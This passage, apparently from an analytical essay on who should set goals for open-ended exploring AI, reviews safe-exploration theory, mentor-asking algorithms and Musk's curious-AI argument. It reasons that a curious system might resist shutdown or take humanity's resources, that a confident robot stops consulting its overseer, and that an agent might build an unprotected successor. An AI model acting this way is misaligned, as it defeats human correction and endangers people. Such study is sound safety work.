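Gershman gives a mathematical reason to accept the first four steps. His agent alternates between choosing a goal and pursuing it, but he points out that such an agent can always be rewritten as an ordinary one with a single reward function. To do this for the laboratory robot, we would add its current goal and its estimates to the description of its state. Choosing a goal then becomes one more action, and the formula for choosing goals becomes the reward. Described this way, a robot that changes its goal every hour would have one objective that never changes. Gershman also cites the philosopher David Hume, who called reason the "slave of the passions". Hume thought that reasoning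 can find ways to get what we want but can't by itself make us want anything.

Evolution is a problem for the fifth step. Nobody chooses their own inborn drives, so the first four steps apply to humans as well. But natural selection produced those drives without intending anything, so a starting rule doesn't need someone to design it.

AI systems, unlike humans, do have builders, but this is a fact about how AI systems come about and isn't logically necessary. Builders also have influence they never intended. For example, one of Fujimura's agents apparently turned to questions about storage because of the limits on its computer.

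Evolution also shows that a chooser's goals can end up far from the rule it starts with. Gershman takes examples from the *Guinness Book of World Records*, such as Terry Burrows, who cleaned three standard office windows in 9.14 seconds, and Bruce Masters, who visited 46,495 pubs. Natural selection helps to explain why people have drives at all and why few enjoy falling off cliffs, but it would be odd to conclude that it set Masters the goal of visiting so many pubs.

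### Whether a starting rule settles the later goals

The same gap can open up in a system that rewrites its own rule. Suppose that the laboratory robot divides its effort between novelty and reliability, and that $w_k$ is the share it gives to novelty in week $k$. Each week it moves that share halfway towards the value $x_k$ that its latest results recommend:

$$w_{k+1}=\tfrac12 w_k+\tfrac12 x_k .$$

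After ten weeks, the designer's starting value has a weight of only 1/1,024 in the current one. If two designers start their robots at 0.2 and 0.8, and both robots get the same recommendations, their shares will end up less than 0.001 apart. By then, each share depends almost entirely on the results and on the rule the designers chose for revising it.

Other rules magnify small differences. If each revision doubled the gap between two starting values, a gap of 0.0001 would grow to about 0.1 after ten weekly revisions. The starting value would then strongly affect the outcome, but a designer who couldn't predict the outcome that precisely would have no real control over it.

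A system could also rewrite its method of revision. If it judges every proposed change by its current rule, it will accept only changes that rule favours, so much of the original aim may survive. A system built to find safe drugs might adopt a better test for toxicity, but it would have no reason to start playing chess. This protection fails if the system misjudges a change, or if its rule rewards new rules just for being new.

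It therefore seems reasonable to say that a person sets a goal if they could roughly foresee it and could have changed it by choosing differently. By this standard, Jin and colleagues set the goals of their reward-free algorithm, because they knew it would try to reach every state in turn. Fujimura set a broad area but not the five questions the agents eventually studied.

The argument from logic shows that every system starts with something it didn't choose, but not that people have to write the objective, pick the goals or approve what the system does. If they should, the reason has to come from competence, interests or safety.

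### The argument from competence

The argument from competence is that whoever is best at choosing goals should choose them, and that people are currently best at it. The second premise is empirical, and one piece of evidence for it is that the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their most ambitious aims within hours.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI changing biology but it won’t cure all diseases*, no general system can yet choose an important question, devise an unfamiliar experiment and know whether the answer matters. One of its examples is Robin, an AI research system. Its users chose the goal, which was to find treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin went through 551 papers in half an hour and suggested helping certain eye cells to get rid of waste. Human researchers tested several of the drugs it suggested, and two of them improved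 that ability in cells.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives a deeper reason to doubt that today's machines can choose well. Most machine-learning systems learn by reducing their prediction errors on data that people have organised, so they inherit the concepts in those data. In the mid-nineteenth century, the physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found that they were more common on low ground. He blamed bad air, which he thought collected there. In fact, the low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. A system trained on Farr's records might have predicted the deaths better than he did, but it couldn't have found the cause, because the records were organised around air.

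This limit applies to systems that learn from a fixed set of records. A system that runs its own experiments could have tested the water. It would still have needed a reason to consider water, and the two sides disagree about whether machines can come up with such reasons. Asimov Press doesn't think the limit is permanent either, and calls for AI that can devise new concepts.

*AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (Albergotti, 2026) reverses the competence argument by applying Sutton's "bitter lesson" to biology. Sutton's lesson was that AI researchers' own knowledge got in the way of progress, and the biggest advances came when they let powerful computers take over. Albergotti expects the same in medicine, where he reports that a new generation of drugs came from brute-force analysis of huge datasets rather than from elegant hypotheses. But his examples concern how researchers find a drug,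 and people still set the goal of treating a disease. The bitter lesson is therefore a better argument for letting machines choose hypotheses than for letting them choose priorities.

A fair test would give the same agents two sets of questions, one written by experienced researchers and one by machines, with the same budget for each set. Judges who didn't know where each question came from would assess the finished studies, ideally after other scientists had had time to use the results. If the machines' questions did as well in several fields, the argument from competence would fail in those fields. Neither the trial with 936 agents nor Fujimura's included such a comparison.

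Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks people would keep a role even alongside extremely capable AI scientists, but he told Undark in *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* that it isn't clear how large that role would be. The competence argument can't guarantee a permanent role. It also rests on the assumption that the judges know what makes a question important.

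### Rewards from the world instead of from human judges

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to training AI on human prejudgement, their term for an expert deciding whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. A system trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards instead, which come from measurable effects in the world. An agent that designs materials might be rewarded for their measured strength, and one that works on global warming for lower carbon dioxide levels.

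People can be part of the world the agent measures. If somebody eats a cake and says it was tasty, that report is a grounded reward, whereas an expert's opinion of the recipe is a prejudgement.

Silver and Sutton also explain how a person could direct such an agent:

1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network turns this into a reward by selecting and combining measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken.
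3. The agent learns to increase that reward.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses these reports to adjust the network.

The agent pursues the measurements, while the network changes to increase the user's satisfaction. People therefore still set the top-level goal, but they no longer judge each action or write the detailed reward. This addresses the competence argument without giving up human purposes. However, the proposal depends on the user noticing when something is wrong, and satisfaction is itself a proxy, since a user might be happy with a training programme that is slowly damaging their knees.

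Both men have since started companies to pursue this approach. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which he hopes will build a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes the aim of Sutton's company, Oak Lab, as agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". An agent can learn from experience while pursuing a goal that a person has set, so neither statement shows that Silver or Sutton wants people to stop setting goals.

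Gershman lists Jürgen Schmidhuber among the researchers who used a model's prediction errors to guide exploration and the choice of goals, in work that goes back to 1991. Hughes and colleagues also credit him with an early example of a system that keeps adjusting the difficulty of tasks to what an agent can do. In such systems, a person writes the rule that the program uses to set tasks.

Jeff Clune, who has proposed "AI-generating algorithms" as another route to general AI, gives human knowledge a larger role. Hughes and colleagues quote his phrase "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets" to describe how people make discoveries. He also co-authored OMNI-EPIC (2024), which uses a model of what humans find interesting to guide an open-ended search. Clune and Silver can both favour machines that choose their own tasks while disagreeing about the value of human data. Silver thinks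 such data limit what a machine can discover, whereas OMNI-EPIC uses them to help keep the search on things that people care about.

### The argument from interests

Exploration uses money, equipment and attention that could serve some other purpose, and its results help some people and may harm others. If people should have a say in decisions that affect them, they should have a say in what exploring systems look for.

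Better machines don't weaken this argument. Patients might let a superior machine choose which compounds to test, but skill in chemistry doesn't entitle it to decide whether to work on a common mild disease or a rare fatal one. That choice depends partly on how much weight each group of patients should get. The argument is stronger for social questions. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that Silver told Wired a superintelligence should discover new forms of government and economics by itself. If a machine found a promising form of government, the people who would live under it would still have a strong claim to decide whether to adopt it.

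The argument doesn't automatically favour scientists either. David Leslie, who directs research on ethics and responsible innovation at The Alan Turing Institute, told Undark that past injustices have shaped who gets to do science and whose questions go unanswered. A laboratory that chooses its own questions may represent patients no better than a machine that surveyed those patients. The people affected may also want to decide whether to build such systems at all. Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, calls that question urgent and rarely discussed.

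### Open-endedness depends on the observer

The definition of an open-ended system in Hughes and colleagues makes part of this argument precise. They imagine an observer who studies the first $t$ things that a system produces and then tries to predict a later one, number $T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

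- Novelty: however much the observer has studied, there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict. For every $t$ and every $T>t$, there is a $T'>T$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.
- Learnability: studying more of the past always makes a later item easier to predict. Whenever $t<t'<T$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.

Both conditions depend on the observer, so the same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find each design new but could never learn from it. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs new and learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them but might find nothing new.

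Suppose a laboratory machine produces a series of findings, and an observer who remembers everything predicts finding $T$ with an average error of $T-t$ after seeing the first $t$ findings. Later findings are harder to predict and further study reduces the error, so the system meets both conditions. A chemist who can keep only 10 findings in mind has the same error up to the tenth finding, but after that the error stays at $T-10$ however many more the chemist reads. Learnability therefore fails for the chemist after the tenth finding. It fails for a computer that can keep 1,000 findings in memory only after the thousandth. Between the tenth and the thousandth finding, the computer can still learn from the system although the chemist no longer can.

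Hughes and colleagues therefore treat human observers as the most important ones for safety, because people can't properly supervise discoveries they don't understand. They call a model that judges what is interesting on people's behalf a "proxy observer", and like any proxy, it can be wrong.

If the machine is the only observer and can change its own measure of error, it might also count itself open-ended while finding out nothing that would interest anybody else. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix its measure in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, the observer could ignore what the system produced and make up its own series of new and learnable items.

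The definition identifies who can learn from a system, but not who should direct it. Someone still has to judge whether the results are worth having, because a series of increasingly ingenious poisons could meet both conditions for a human chemist. Hughes and colleagues also warn that an open-ended system in a broad field might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

### Knowledge that nobody asked for

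Important discoveries often answer questions that the public never asked. In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell replaced many separate laws about electricity and magnetism with a small set of equations. Asimov Press points out that the equations implied waves that nobody had yet detected, which later became the basis of radio. If the people affected had chosen Maxwell's research topics, they could not have asked for radio, and many of its eventual listeners had not yet been born.

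This is a good objection to letting people vote on each research question. It is weaker against the argument from interests, because radio turned out to be valuable for what it did for people. The people affected could accept that they can't foresee the most useful discoveries, and set aside part of a budget for research with no stated use. They would then set the purpose and the limits, and leave the goals to the researchers or machines.

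If knowledge is valuable in itself, even when nobody benefits from it or knows it, a machine could do something worthwhile by exploring for its own sake. People would still have to weigh that value against the resources and risks involved, because a telescope built out of pure curiosity needs land and money, and a dangerous experiment puts its neighbours at risk. The value of knowledge alone is no reason to deny a say to the people who supply those resources or bear those risks.

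### The argument from safety

The safety argument for human control is that objectives usually leave something out, and a system that pursues an incomplete objective can cause unintended harm, some of it permanent. People should therefore keep enough control over the goals to prevent such harm, even if machines chose better questions on average, because one disaster could outweigh many good choices.

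A critic could accept all this and still argue that people may only need to set limits, not goals. If the laboratory robot can't touch an untested mixture without a chemist's approval, it may not matter who chose the question it is investigating. However, people can only write limits for dangers they have thought of, and an exploring system may find others.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. But they say people can correct a bad reward step by step when its effects begin to worry them, and that physical experiments take time, which may slow dangerous progress. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Correction works only if somebody notices the problem while they can still repair the damage.

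### Machines that learn what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes an alternative to people writing the objective or machines inventing their own. His machines would aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and would treat people's choices and instructions as evidence of them. Hughes and colleagues cite two papers he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, in 2016 and 2017, as a possible path towards more controllable open-ended systems.

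Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask. Let $u$ be the value to the chemist of trying a particular mixture, and let doing nothing be worth 0. If the robot acts without asking, it expects $\mathbb{E}[u]$. If it asks a chemist who always answers correctly, the experiment goes ahead only when $u$ is positive, so the robot expects

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[u],0).$$

Asking is never worse than acting alone or doing nothing, as long as it takes no time or other resources. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the experiment is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting alone is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times20=4$ on average. Asking is worth $0.8\times10=8$ on average, because the chemist refuses when the experiment's value is negative.

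The main difficulty is that people make mistakes, so the machine needs a theory of how their choices relate to what they want. If the chemist gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking is worth

$$0.8(1-e)\times10-0.2e\times20=8-12e .$$

This falls below 4 once the chemist is wrong more than a third of the time, and a robot that maximises expected value will then act without asking. The robot also asks less readily as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the experiment is worth 10, acting alone is worth 9.7 and asking is worth $9.9-10.1e$, so it will ask only if the chemist is wrong less than about 2% of the time. That would be sensible if the robot's confidence were justified, but if it has misunderstood the chemist, it will stop asking when it most needs to be corrected.

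Exploration makes this harder, because people have no settled preferences about discoveries they haven't imagined. The chemist may know that an explosion would be bad but have no view on an unknown kind of molecule until somebody explains what it does. The machine would have to show people unexpected results and learn from their reactions, but how it presents a result could influence the reaction. It would also need a way to combine the preferences of people who disagree, which brings back the question of whose interests count.

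A person still has to write the starting rule, including a theory of how people make mistakes and a choice of whose preferences count. But people could leave the detailed objective open and keep correcting it as they learn what they want. Hughes and colleagues doubt that existing methods are enough for this, because open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to correct and their designers want them to be unpredictable. They write that directing such a system without ending its open-endedness is an open problem.

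## How free exploration can cause harm, and what theory offers against it

An exploring system can do serious harm just by trying things, even if its objective is well written. Suppose that the laboratory robot has 200 untested mixtures to try, and that each one independently has a 1% chance of destroying the laboratory. The chance that the laboratory survives all the tests is

$$0.99^{200}\approx 0.13.$$

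To keep the total risk to 5%, the risk of each test would have to be about 1 in 3,900. The robot couldn't confirm such a low risk by trial alone, because it would need about 11,700 similar tests without an accident to be 95% confident of it.

### Why trial and error fails where there are traps

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lists the usual forms of this assumption: rewards have a lower limit, the environment resets after each episode, or the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then try everything, because the loss from its early mistakes shrinks as a share of the total. This no longer holds if the environment contains a trap, where a mistake keeps causing losses forever.

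*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has to guess which is which and cannot try again, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result without further information.

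Some researchers avoid the problem by lowering the standard, asking only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent in Hell meets this standard immediately, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

### The theorem on exploration and destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even the lower standard leads to disaster. Its formal name is asymptotic optimality. Let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)$ be the best value that any policy could achieve in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_t$, and let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)$ be the value of the agent's own policy. The values run from 0 to 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

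$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)\to 0$$

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The theorem adds an assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven", that no course of action brings the agent's value ever closer to the maximum of 1. Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent no longer keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

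If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing most of its other abilities. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction.

The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that the agent tries some dangerous procedure $n$ times and never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
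2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give maximum reward for ever after one more try.
3. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it would also stop trying in the second one and miss the reward. It would therefore not be asymptotically optimal.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore repeat the procedure without end.
5. If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $k$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which falls to zero.

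With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%.

The theorem rules out a combination that a designer might want: an agent that is sure to find the best policy in any computable environment and is also safe in one with traps. It covers only agents with that guarantee, which no practical robot has, and it gives no date for the disaster, so it is not a forecast about existing machines.

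### What a cautious agent gives up

An agent can escape the theorem by ceasing to explore, but it may then miss something valuable for ever. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The familiar action always pays 1/2. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. At the start, the agent believes there is a 25% chance that the second action already pays and a 50% chance that it never will. One wasted step costs it a tenth of its future value, so trying the second action once is worth at least

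$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.45=0.5875,$$

which is more than 0.5. Now suppose that the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the action will ever pay is now only 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the payments were due to start at step 150, the agent will earn half of what it could have earned and will never find out.

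Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable behaviour. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

### Limits on expected cost

Since an agent can't safely learn about traps by falling into them, it has to get the information in some other way. One approach is to give it a measure of harm and a limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its reward subject to

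$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c_1+c_2+\dots+c_T\right]\le d,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of any harm at step $t$ and $d$ is the most harm that the designer will accept on average. No amount of reward can make up for exceeding the limit, which is the advantage over an ordinary penalty.

The weakness is that the formula limits only the average loss. Suppose that losing the laboratory would cost £10 million and that the limit is £10,000 per experiment. The robot may then run any experiment with up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the laboratory. If it runs 1,000 experiments at that maximum risk, the chance of losing the laboratory is about 63%. The formula also treats such an experiment the same as one that is certain to break £10,000 worth of glass.

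A designer can improve on this by assigning a cost of 1 to losing the laboratory and 0 to everything else, and applying the limit to the whole programme of experiments. A limit of 0.01 then caps the total risk of losing the laboratory at 1%. The robot still needs to know the risks before it acts.

Methods that learn the costs along the way need a safe policy to start from. According to Liaw and Plaut, they generally assume that the policy stays below the limit by a known amount and that no single step can exceed the limit by more than a known amount. To see why both matter, suppose that the limit is 5, the safe policy costs 4, and nothing the robot could do would cost more than 100. The robot can then follow an untested policy with probability $p$ as long as

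$$4(1-p)+100p\le5,$$

which allows $p$ to be about 1%. If the worst possible cost were 10,000, $p$ could be only about 0.01%, and if the cost had no upper limit, the robot could not explore at all. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine two algorithms that guarantee to stay within limits they don't know at first. Both also need periodic resets and must be able to observe the costs.

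People therefore have to define harm, quantify it and supply a policy that is already safe. If they forget a kind of harm, the robot will receive no penalty for causing it. Specification gaming often starts with the same kind of omission.

### Testing only what is probably safe

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies a safety test to each option before trying it. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes how to use it to tune the flight controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors:

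1. People choose a minimum acceptable performance and supply controller settings that they know to be safe.
2. After each flight, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates how well every other setting would perform and how uncertain each estimate is. The uncertainty is usually small for settings close to those already tested.
3. The algorithm counts a setting as safe only if a pessimistic estimate of its performance is above the minimum.
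4. Among the safe settings, it picks out those that might be better than the best so far and those that might reveal further safe settings.
5. It tests whichever of these has the most uncertain performance, and repeats.

If $\mu(a)$ is the estimate for option $a$ and $\sigma(a)$ is its standard deviation, a rule with a margin of three standard deviations accepts the option when

$$\mu(a)-3\sigma(a)\ge J_{\min}.$$

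Suppose the threshold $J_{\min}$ is zero. A mixture with an estimate of 2.0 ± 0.5 has a pessimistic value of 0.5 and passes. One with an estimate of 1.0 ± 0.5 has a pessimistic value of −0.5 and fails, although it is probably safe. The robot can then test a similar mixture that passes. If the result narrows the failed mixture's estimate to 1.0 ± 0.3, its pessimistic value rises to 0.1 and the robot may try it. The set of permitted mixtures grows outwards in this way.

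The version in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) models the objective and the safety constraints as separate quantities, so the robot could look for a useful mixture while keeping the temperature below a limit.

Even with a margin of three standard deviations, the risk adds up over repeated tests. If the model is right and its errors follow a normal distribution, an option that only just passes has a 0.135% chance of being unsafe. Over 200 independent tests of such options, the chance of at least one unsafe test is about 24%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a margin of about 3.9 standard deviations.

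An error in the model could matter more than the width of the margin. The Gaussian process typically assumes that similar options have similar results, so it may miss a mixture that stays cool up to a certain concentration and then explodes. Its estimates also stop being reliable if someone changes the equipment. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes SafeOpt as a method for settings where one decision does not change the situation for the next. That suits separate tests on a bench but not a robot that might walk into a room it can't leave.

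The starting set also limits what the robot can discover. Suppose it starts with a 5% solution, solutions between 10% and 20% explode, and a 40% solution is safe and useful. The robot will stop short of 10% and never learn about the 40% solution unless somebody adds it to the starting set.

### Doing nothing as the safe option

If nobody can supply a set of safe experiments, the agent may still be able to decline to act. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has a policy for familiar situations and must decide, in each new situation, whether to use it. Declining always gives a reward of 0. Using the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit, and the agent learns the reward only if it uses the policy. The rewards for using the policy in two situations differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the situations.

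Caution is necessary in this model. Suppose the payoff is $1-L\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the distance from the most familiar situation, and that extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite. An algorithm that always goes ahead on the first step then has infinite expected loss.

But caution is not always enough. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the policy might work perfectly or fail disastrously, and the agent can't find out which without risking the disaster. In less extreme conditions, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation, and stops acting where the results show harm. Its average shortfall from the best possible decisions goes to zero if the situations keep coming from one fixed distribution. The bound on its losses grows exponentially with the number of features needed to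 describe a situation, so the result is most useful when there are few features.

Doing nothing also has to be safe. A chemistry robot can leave a bottle closed, but a quadrotor that stops its motors in mid-air will crash.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can also ask someone who already knows what to do. In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, the payoff $\mu_t$ at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding one altogether. When the agent asks for help, the mentor shows it what to do in the current situation. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own:

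$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{mentor's action})-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{agent's action}).$$

The main assumption, "local generalisation", is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If a mentor recommends an action in situation $x'$, taking it in situation $x$ adds at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$ to the chance of catastrophe. A chemist's advice about a mixture at 20°C might still be good at 21°C but not at 80°C.

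Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks the mentor can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and divide that range into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one is safe there doesn't help in any other section. An agent that has asked about only a few hundred sections must guess in nearly all the rest. With $L=1$, a wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But over a million steps the agent makes nearly half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only a few in a million, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

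Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by adding a condition. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn from examples if mistakes were harmless. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose an action by predicting what the mentor would do.
2. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that action.
3. If even that situation is too different from the present one, ask the mentor and follow the advice.
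4. Otherwise, take the predicted action.
5. Also ask at random from time to time, to keep improving the predictions.

The agent makes few mistakes because of the random questions, and the similarity test limits the harm from each one. As the number of steps grows, total regret and the share of steps where the agent asks for help go to zero.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible changes and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into Hell on its first step can't count as successful. As before, the average shortfall and the rate at which the agent asks for help both go to zero. They know of no earlier proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient under such conditions.

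An agent can still need a great deal of help even if the fraction of steps on which it asks goes to zero. If $n$ features describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ in the 2024 paper and $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in the 2025 one. The table shows these bounds for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Features describing a situation | Steps with a question, 2024 rate | Steps with a question, 2025 rate |
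|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

The figures show how the bounds grow but don't predict what a particular robot would need. Still, a camera image has far more than 100 features, so in the worst case the robot would have to ask almost all the time. The 2025 paper acknowledges that with many features its bounds barely improve on constant supervision, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, and recognising unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem.

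Cohen and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a small grid world. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all its exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. Each of the grid's 100 squares had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps, whose locations it knew, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on only 6.7% of its steps, and earned more than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor made Mentee's exploration safe, but there is no general guarantee that Mentee will avoid traps when it acts on what it has learned.

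All of these methods need a mentor who knows what is safe. That is a reasonable requirement for a surgical robot working beside a surgeon, but it is harder to meet at the mixing bench, where even the chemist may not know what a new mixture will do. The chemist can always refuse to allow the mixture, which keeps the laboratory safe, but then no one learns what it does.

### Making an agent afraid of novelty

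Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, combine a mentor with an agent that expects the worst from anything new. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as $-L$ is possible. Once it has got used to high rewards, it has little to gain from a new plan and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ for ever, the value it expects is at most

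$$1-(L+1)p.$$

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With $L=999$, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough to trigger this. The mentor also takes over at random moments to explore, but less often as time passes.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that, if $L$ is large enough, the agent will never cause an event recognisable by a short computer program unless a mentor has caused it first. The designer doesn't need to list the dangerous events, but each extra bit of program length doubles the $L$ needed for protection.

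This protection also blocks harmless discoveries, because the agent won't produce a result that takes more skill than any mentor has. No one can run the agent exactly as defined, because it considers every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without this protection, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### The claim that a curious AI would be benign

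A very different proposal relies on curiosity itself to prevent harm. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, argued in 2023 that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe.

There is a serious argument that a purely curious system would want to keep people alive, because it would value whatever it could learn from. Earth has rocks and weather to study, as Mars does, but it also has eight billion people who keep producing new languages, inventions and institutions. Killing them would destroy a source of knowledge that the system might never be able to recreate. The system would have a further reason to leave them alone if it didn't yet know what it would want to study later. A system built to make as much steel as possible would have no use for people once it could run the factories itself,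 but a curious one might always have more to learn from them.

Whether a curious AI would stay interested in people depends on what "curious" means. Laurent Orseau began publishing work on ideal knowledge-seeking agents in 2011. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, these agents don't have to balance exploration against exploitation, because exploring is all they do. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes an entropy-seeking agent, which maximises surprise, and an information-seeking agent, which maximises information gain. The two behave alike in a world without randomness, but in a world with randomness the entropy-seeking agent has the noisy-TV problem and might prefer to fill the Earth with screens of static.

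The information-seeking agent ignores the static, so it suits Musk's argument better. But it may lose interest in people over time. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent whose initial uncertainty is finite has only a finite amount of information to gain. People would still surprise it in small ways, but once it had learned the rules behind their behaviour, those surprises would teach it nothing.

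An agent could also be dangerous while it is still curious. Inq, one of the agents in the experiment with traps, explores like an information-seeking agent, and the theorem on destruction applies to it even without the "No Heaven" assumption. The theorem covers every event, so if Inq kept the power to cause the death of everyone on Earth, it would eventually do so.

### Why interest in people is not concern for them

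Learning takes energy, materials and time, which people also use. Suppose a curious system can divide 100 units of resources between people and its own telescopes and laboratories. If it leaves $x$ units to people, it learns $\sqrt{x}$ from them and $3\sqrt{100-x}$ from its instruments. It learns the most in total when it leaves people 10 units.

If people need at least 20 units of resources to survive, the system learns 31.3 in total by keeping them alive and 30 by taking everything. It therefore keeps them alive, as Musk would expect, but on the bare minimum. If they need 40 units, keeping them alive lowers the total to 29.6, so the system takes everything. People are equally interesting in both cases, but in the second the system could learn more by using their resources for something else.

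The numbers are invented. If the system learned much more from people than from its instruments, it would leave people most of the resources. But it would also have reason to study only a small sample of them, since it would probably learn less from the billionth person than from the first. It might use recordings in place of some of the others.

A curious system would also have a reason to keep running. If it expects to learn 10 units a day for another 1,000 days, switching it off today would mean 10,000 fewer units learned. It would therefore do better to prevent the shutdown, unless it expected to learn more by allowing it, for example because a better system would continue its work and it counted that system's knowledge as its own. A system that avoids traps could still harm people, because an action that kills them may leave it free to go on learning.

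Finally, some of the most informative experiments on people would be terrible for them. Causing a famine, for example, could teach a researcher a lot about how societies respond to one. Human scientists avoid such experiments, either because they care about the people involved or because rules forbid it, and neither reason comes from curiosity. A designer could add similar rules or concern to a curious system, but people's safety would then depend on how well the designer had expressed them.

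## How much autonomy exploring systems are given, and on what evidence

There is no known theoretical method for making an unrestricted exploring system safe, so the people who run one have to choose which decisions to leave to it. They can divide its autonomy into at least four permissions: to choose questions, act on the world, spend resources, and change its own objective.

### Four permissions

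The laboratory robot could have any of these permissions without the other three.

| Permission | What the robot does if it has only this one | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose questions | It decides that tomorrow's question is what the learnable machine does on its third setting. A chemist runs the tests. | A wasted day |
| Act on the world | It presses buttons and handles bottles as it sees fit to answer a chemist's question, within a fixed budget. | Damage, some of it permanent |
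| Spend resources | It decides how much computing time to buy for a simulation that a chemist has designed. | Loss of the whole budget |
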